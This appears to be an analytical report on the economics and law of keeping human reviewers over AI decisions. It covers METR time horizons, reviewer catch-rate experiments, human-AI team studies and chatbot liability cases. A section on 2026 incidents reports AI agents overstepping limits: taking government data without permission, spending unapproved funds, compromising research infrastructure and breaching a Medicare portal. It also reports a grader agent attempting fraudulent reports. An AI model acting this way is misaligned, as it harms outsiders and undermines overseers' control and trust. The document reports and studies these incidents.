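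The pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

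A firm that wants to remove its reviewers needs an AI that is far more than 80% reliable. In the lender's case, a reviewer was worth the cost until the AI's error rate fell below 0.67%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly.

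That expectation is about the rate of growth, and the starting point may be very low. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of less than 20 seconds. METR also fitted a curve that counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, and extending that curve gives about four minutes. Neither estimate is very reliable, but the gap between them shows that a firm can learn little from a 50% horizon of 12 hours about work where one error in a hundred is too many.

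### How the two measures fit together

METR finds exponential growth and Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton find near-stagnation, but they measure different things. METR's time horizon shows how long a task can be before the average success rate drops to a chosen level. The Princeton metrics mostly keep the tasks fixed and measure whether success is repeatable, whether it survives small changes, and whether the agent gives a useful warning when it is unlikely to succeed.

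METR's curve also shows why errors can fall more slowly than horizons grow. If β stays constant, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. A model with a horizon eight times longer would then fail about a third as often on a task where failures were already rare.

That pace would still be fast enough to matter to the lender, whose reviewer stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls to a third of its current level. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows eightfold in about 11 months. AI may well improve more slowly at loan decisions than at software tasks with clear right answers. But if METR is right that higher reliability follows the same trend, premise 1 weakens within a few years for any fixed, easily checked task.

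### Agents in ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, the tasks METR uses for its horizons are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and software can usually score the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers AI agents in the company's own research, reports results much less impressive than the horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

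Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with METR's scale. Naam estimates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on METR's scale as in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than METR's own measurements, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A firm with messy work should expect its agents to do worse than the benchmarks suggest.

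Tests of the newest models give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Failures of judgement are especially awkward for a firm because someone must use judgement to notice them.

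Many firms already limit how far an agent can go by itself. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems. In 68% of them, the agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Short runs limit how much errors compound, since an agent that is 99% accurate per step still completes about 90% of ten-step tasks. In addition, 74% of the systems rely mainly on people to evaluate how well the agent works, though this doesn't mean that someone approves every decision.

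This study is probably the best evidence that firms keep people involved without being ordered to, but it doesn't show why. Firms might limit agents to ten steps because they fear lawsuits, or just as plausibly because the agents stop being useful after ten steps, in which case the limit will rise as agents improve. The study also dates from 2025, when agents were much weaker.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

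In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had acted against their developers' wishes, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October there were 19, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent took data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with funds its testers had not given it. In both cases the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was acceptable, then went ahead.

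The failures also harmed OpenAI itself. On 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security. It also paused some training and restricted its advanced models. Later it cut off live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring, Forlini reports. Lost training time is expensive for a company in a race, and OpenAI lost it without a court's intervention. This supports the reply's claim that failures can restrain a firm by themselves. But OpenAI responded with tighter controls and more monitoring rather than putting a person in charge of each decision, and some of the training soon resumed.

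The cost of harm to outsiders is much less certain. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. If so, damages would probably be small, and the larger threat to OpenAI is new regulation. Regulation would also apply to its competitors, so it gives OpenAI less reason to be more careful than they are.

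Late discovery further reduces the share of the loss that the firm bears. Three of the four cases OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but the company didn't learn of them until August or September. A victim who doesn't know about a breach can't sue, complain or claim on an insurance policy. The reports are also voluntary, so a firm that monitors less well and discloses less might bear almost none of the loss from the same behaviour.

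These incidents also give reason to doubt that better models will make premise 1 obsolete. A less capable agent would have stopped when a website refused it access, whereas OpenAI described the one that took the government data as "highly persistent". Greater ability can therefore increase the loss from each failure even as failures become rarer. Training may also make some failures more common. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's conduct on the government website as a problem. In another case, from October, an agent working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

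## What human reviewers catch

An agent's failures justify paying a reviewer only if the reviewer notices them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people get worse at noticing failures as the machine gets better, and called this an irony of automation. She reasoned that as a machine does more of the work, its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it matters most.

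*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. It is a position paper that argues from other people's research and contains no experiment of its own. It describes several ways a reviewer's catch rate could fall. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They also stop looking closely when errors are rare, since nearly every check turns up nothing. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user starts approving requests without reading them. Reviewers who no longer do the underlying work also gradually forget how, and newcomers who have always had the AI may never learn.

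The evidence for skill loss is probably the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which measures how many errors a reviewer catches. A simpler reason to expect the catch rate to fall is that better AI systems presumably stop making the obvious mistakes first, so the remaining ones are harder to see, even for a reviewer who is as alert as ever.

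Human review saves less when the AI makes fewer errors, and less still if the reviewer also catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the lender's AI halves its error rate to 1% and the reviewer's catch rate slips from 60% to 40%. The saving from review drops from $24 per application to $8, barely more than the $7.98 the review costs. With a steady catch rate, the saving would have been $12. Borrowers also gain less from the better AI. It makes half as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls by only a quarter, from 80 to 60 per 10,000 applications.

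Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make reviewers' work even harder. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A firm that already has the AI and is thinking of removing the people cares mainly about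 whether the combination beats the AI alone.

Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

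Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. When sorting bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, premise 5 is doubtful, because once AI overtakes people at a task, adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's alone.

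A reviewer does harm by spoiling more correct answers than they repair wrong ones. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Zhong that scores each decision-maker by their chance of correcting an existing error divided by their chance of introducing a new one. Whoever has the highest score should decide last. In the notation of the break-even formula, the reviewer's score is d/f. If both kinds of error cost the same, even a free reviewer helps only when

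**d/f > (1 − p)/p**

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, so the threshold rises as the AI improves. The lender's reviewer scores 0.60/0.01, or 60, which exceeds the threshold of 49 when the AI errs on 2% of cases but not the threshold of 99 when it errs on 1%. The lender can keep using this reviewer for longer as the AI improves only because a wrongly overturned decision costs it a tenth as much as an AI error.

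The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some extraction errors probably remain. A more basic weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI working alone, so a firm can't use most of this research to decide whether to keep its reviewers.

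### Fact-checkers who overrule the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared several ways of dividing work between people and AI. In July 2024 they asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate, made without web access, of the chance that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. In September a second group of about 2,000 people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements.

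| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't see the AI's estimate | 68.9% | – |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Full delegation to AI beat only the arrangement in which people decided every case, and only in the second group. In the first group, assisted people scored 73.5%, about the same as the AI. Hadfield and Koh overstate the result when they summarise the experiment as showing that full delegation beats combinations of people and AI.

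People improved on the AI when it was unsure, judging 62% of statements correctly when its estimate was 50%. When it was confident, they would have done better by copying it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was most uncertain, but the reduced effort hurt accuracy much less than their overconfidence did. Of the statements that participants in the first group called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI's estimates their proper weight would add only 0.1 points.

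These reviewers mainly erred by overruling the AI when it was right, which the break-even formula counts under f, rather than by approving whatever it recommended. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. A firm that worries only about automation bias could push its reviewers to disagree more and end up with worse decisions.

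The researchers then used their measurements to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but their reviews would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, down from 2.3. That is one extra correct answer for every 35 statements a person checks, compared with one for every 20 before. At the lender's $6 per review, the cost of avoiding an error would rise from about $120 to about $210. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall by more than three points, and the firm would be worse off even if those people worked for free.

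These figures are predictions that assume people would respond to Sol's estimates exactly as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were also amateurs who spent about 47 seconds on each statement. But the figures may understate Sol's accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors, they blamed 12 on wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

### Supervising software agents

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a single answer, because the reviewer has to work out what could have gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed some automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic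 functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Laziness explains little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but they often just reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's bill but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero, but an equally sensible test with a cancelled charge would not have. In 35 cases people produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they misread it.

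Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The experiment gives their reply some support, since frequent use of agents did not seem to teach people to supervise them.

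Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that vigilance fades quickly. In a task right after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, people fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits what one regular AI user had told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

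The 39% average is only a rough guide to other work, because the rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. The average may well be too high for most deployed agents. Two thirds of the agent's programs contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent fails once in a hundred tasks. But they also had little at stake, and some said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

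People who supervise web agents miss errors too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and made up an estimate. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

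There is much less evidence about professionals doing their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, point out that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. They studied developers who use software agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut would miss the silent defects, which passed tests.

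### Which remedies work

The best-tested remedy is to have people review fewer cases. When Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases it was confident about, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points compared with people who decided everything with the AI's help. Human time per statement, averaged over all statements, fell by 55%. Most of the gain came from keeping people away from cases where they would have overruled a correct AI, and people did not get better at the hard cases. The method relies on well-calibrated confidence, which the researchers could provide because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. As Chatrath and colleagues found with clinical audits, agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right.

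Another proposal is for reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't sway them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which people never saw the answer. When people decided every case, hiding the AI's estimate made them spend about four seconds longer on each statement, but their accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.9%. When they decided only the uncertain cases, hiding it made no measurable difference. Neither test let people commit to a view and then revise it. Separate judgements may be more useful if the firm combines them instead of letting the person overrule the AI. In medicine, pooling human and AI diagnoses is more accurate than using either alone because humans and AI make different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

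Better interfaces have produced disappointing results so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed what the task required, what the agent had assumed, and where to find the evidence for each. They tested it on 12 new people, who each judged eight finished tasks, half of them wrong. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. The published percentages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in it was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6.

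Feedback looks more promising. After participants in the coding experiment saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every participant got the feedback and there was no control group. Their confidence hardly changed, so they still couldn't tell which of their approvals might be wrong.

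Deliberate friction means making people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems with this kind of friction. That is a commercial problem for companies that sell agents, because they compete partly on how little effort their products demand.

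Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and training in how to evaluate AI output. They give no figures for how much any of these raises the catch rate. They also give none for planted errors, which are known mistakes the firm slips into the agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. Planting errors is useful even if it doesn't make anyone more careful, because it measures the catch rate, d. A firm that has never done this doesn't know d, however confident its reviewers are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

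### Better oversight or none

Careful review takes time. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Suppose the lender can choose between a quick review, which costs $6 and catches 40% of errors, and a careful one, which costs $12 and catches 60%. Each also spoils about $2 worth of correct decisions per application. The best choice depends on the expected loss without any check, p·L:

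| Expected loss per application without a check | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about $20 | No review |
| About $20 to $30 | Quick review |
| Above about $30 | Careful review |

If the quick review caught only 30% of errors, it would never be the cheapest option. The lender would do better with no review when the expected loss was below about $23 and with the careful review when it was higher.

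A lender that discovers its reviewers catch few errors therefore has a financial reason to change its review process, but whether it should spend more or less on review depends on the expected loss per loan. At the original error rate of 2%, the expected loss is $40, so the lender should pay for careful review. If the error rate falls to 1%, the expected loss is $20 and even the quick review only breaks even. On large loans where an error costs $20,000, the expected loss at that rate is still $200, so careful review is easily worth the money. Premise 2 can therefore hold for the few decisions where errors are expensive and fail for the great majority where they are cheap. A firm that keeps a quick reviewer for the cheap ones is paying for something other than fewer errors, such as having someone to blame.

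## Who pays when an automated decision does harm

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth paying if having one reduces the firm's liability. Whether it does depends on the kind of claim the victim brings. The law governing that claim also largely determines whether the party that removes the human bears the loss (premise 3).

### Four kinds of claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

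**B < P × L**

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The precaution in dispute was keeping a person on board, so Hand faced much the same problem as a firm deciding whether to pay a reviewer.

Few precautions prevent all harm, so the right-hand side should strictly be the harm that the precaution would have prevented. The lender's review costs $7.96 per application and prevents $24 of harm, so a lender that skipped it would be negligent and have to compensate borrowers. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the review costs $7.99 and prevents only $6 of harm. A lender that then drops the reviewer but is otherwise careful owes its borrowers nothing, although its AI still causes $10 of expected loss per application. Negligence law can therefore give lenders a reason to keep the reviewer while the review prevents more harm than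 it costs, but after that the lender's internalised share drops to zero.

Courts rarely have figures for weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that this burden is largely undefined for AI. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its output, and a court might conclude that nobody was negligent. Htin also warns that when nobody can explain a failure, judges may make the opposite mistake, reasoning backwards from the accident and assuming that someone was careless.

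Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them well. A human reviewer can therefore raise a firm's legal risk as well as lower it, because the firm has to pay if the reviewer carelessly approves a bad decision. Software can't be an employee, so the victim of an autonomous AI may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the system. Taken alone, this rule gives firms a reason to remove people from decisions.

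Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that the law should treat a company's AI agents the same way as its human agents. Otherwise, they suggest, employers would have little reason to hire writers, lawyers or doctors, because an AI is cheaper and would also free them from blame. Their rule would remove this escape from blame without favouring people, since a firm that pays the same for an error whoever made it will prefer whichever makes fewer costly errors.

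Misrepresentation covers false statements that someone relies on. Some versions require the victim to show that the speaker was careless, but some consumer laws let a court ban a misleading statement without proof of fault. A reviewer protects the firm mainly by stopping the statement before a customer sees it, which is hard in a live chat.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. Evidence that the maker's own staff reviewed the product is no defence in itself. But if the user was careless, a court may assign the user part of the loss, so a maker can benefit from having a human nominally in charge.

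### Companies and their chatbots

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the same website, passengers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

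Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The defence was odd, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

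The principle matters more to airlines than the money. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing the claim, and most people would probably give up. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers in the same way and ten of them bring a case and win. The airline would pay about C$8,100 for C$650,000 of harm, or just over 1%.

In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in a case against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot had told users that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that none of the material supplied to it contained the false claim. The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control and ruled against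 the company. They also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, reasoning that many people trust a machine's answer more than a person's.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per breach. It also ordered the company to pay €260 to the consumer association that sued, for its warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment in June as not final and open to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German cases as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say, though neither case was decided by a country's highest court.

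Both companies bore the loss, as premise 3 requires, but neither put a person in charge of the chatbot's answers. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. These responses were sensible and cost far less than a reviewer would have.

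Some AI systems produce too much output for people to review. In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10% of these summaries contained mistakes, which they calculate as 16,000 wrong summaries per second. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but nobody could hire enough reviewers to check even a hundredth of that number. If the ruling holds, Google can improve the AI or withdraw the feature. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability might make some AI services unprofitable, and consider that a good result if the services can't be trusted.

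### A software vendor and a supervising driver

In many automated decisions, one company makes the AI and another uses it. *Mobley v. Workday* tests how far the maker is responsible. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and neither awarded damages.

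The theory depends on the allegation that Workday's software took part in decisions instead of applying criteria that employers had set. A vendor therefore has a better defence if its customers' recruiters make the decisions. This protects the employers much less, because under American law a hiring practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. An employer may still be liable if its recruiter approves a biased shortlist.

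The *Benavides* case against Tesla is a clear example of blame being divided between a human supervisor and an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on, when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

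In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

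McGee's presence cut Tesla's share of the compensation by about $86 million. If the car had been driving itself with nobody responsible for watching it, Tesla would have had no driver to share the blame. But the punitive damages exceeded that saving, and the plaintiffs argued partly that Tesla had equipped its human supervisor badly. They said the car should have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The jury found the design defective. This is some evidence that a company can be held liable and punished for relying on a human supervisor who can't be expected to do the job.

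The verdict may still be overturned on appeal. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups supported Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the three missing features weren't yet customary. They warn that if offering one safety feature creates a duty to offer several more, manufacturers will offer none. Florida's attorney general asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the total to about $170 million.

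The Chamber's warning has some force, since a carmaker that sold no driver assistance would face no such claim. But the case also shows how easily a company can escape paying. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. The company had told the plaintiffs that the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Without that researcher, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, more than seven years after the crash, which is very slow for premise 4, since it requires the loss to arrive before the competition is over.

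### New rules in Europe and America

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether it comes inside a device or runs online. It also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Htin highlights a presumption that helps victims when a system is too complex for them to show how it caused the harm, though they must still show that a causal link is likely.

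Human oversight protects a manufacturer less under this directive than it protected Tesla in Florida. If a defect and a third person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation. A court applying the directive to the Key Largo crash could not reduce Tesla's payment to a passer-by on the ground that the driver was mostly to blame, but Tesla might be able to recover some of the money from the driver.

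The directive does much less to discourage firms from removing their own reviewers. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so it generally doesn't cover a bank or hospital that only uses an AI system, unless the bank or hospital substantially changes the system or sells it under its own name. It also covers only some kinds of harm, mostly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Someone who loses money through a wrong answer or a refused loan can't claim under it, and neither can a rejected job applicant.

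The proposed AI Liability Directive would have gone further by presuming AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026). The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. A person harmed by the way a firm uses AI must therefore rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. Europe has thus tightened the rules much more for companies that make AI than for companies that use it and decide whether to keep a human involved.

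Most legal changes in the United States have come from the states. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, as DLA Piper points out, so pointing to a human's carelessness can still help their defence. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

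Texas partly accepts paperwork as proof of care. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, protects developers who follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework or another recognised one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so the protection doesn't block ordinary lawsuits by victims. Htin wants courts to go further and treat compliance with such standards as initial evidence of reasonable care. This would make the law more predictable, but it could also lead firms to spend money on documentation when it would be better spent on catching errors.

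Contracts can shift the loss again after a court has assigned it. A company that bought its chatbot may be able to recover the cost of a claim from the supplier, according to Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*. The amount depends on the contract, and software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a lender pays $100,000 a year for its AI and a fault in it causes a $20 million loss, a vendor with such a limit would owe at most $100,000, or 0.5% of the loss. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, describes how vendors combine these limits with disclaimers and clauses that require the customer to supervise the AI. If something goes wrong, the vendor can then argue that the customer failed to supervise it.

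Such contracts both support and weaken the reply. They leave most of the loss with the firm that chose to automate, as premise 3 requires. But they also reduce the vendor's incentive to build a safer system, and the vendor usually knows more about how the system fails than the firm does.

### Does liability make anyone check?

The economists De Chiara and colleagues model this conflict between motivating the user and motivating the vendor. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky option harms someone else by H, which is larger than V, and the expert loses reputation worth d. An AI system advises the expert on the choice. With probability ρ, the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates and its advice is no better than a coin toss, so the advice is right with an overall probability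 of (1 + ρ)/2. The expert can check the advice at a cost of k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m.

The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but customers can't observe whether it has done so. The table shows the outcomes when the risky option is dangerous enough that the expert wouldn't choose it without advice.

| Who pays for the harm | What the expert does | What the developer does |
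|---|---|---|
| The expert | Checks exactly when a check is worth its cost | Invests nothing in accuracy, because customers can't see the improvement |
| The developer, if the expert followed the AI | Often follows the AI unchecked, unless reputation matters a great deal | Invests in accuracy to reduce its damages, if it expects experts to use the AI |
| The developer if the expert checked, otherwise the expert | Checks too often, sometimes only to shift the liability | Invests only if it expects the expert to check |

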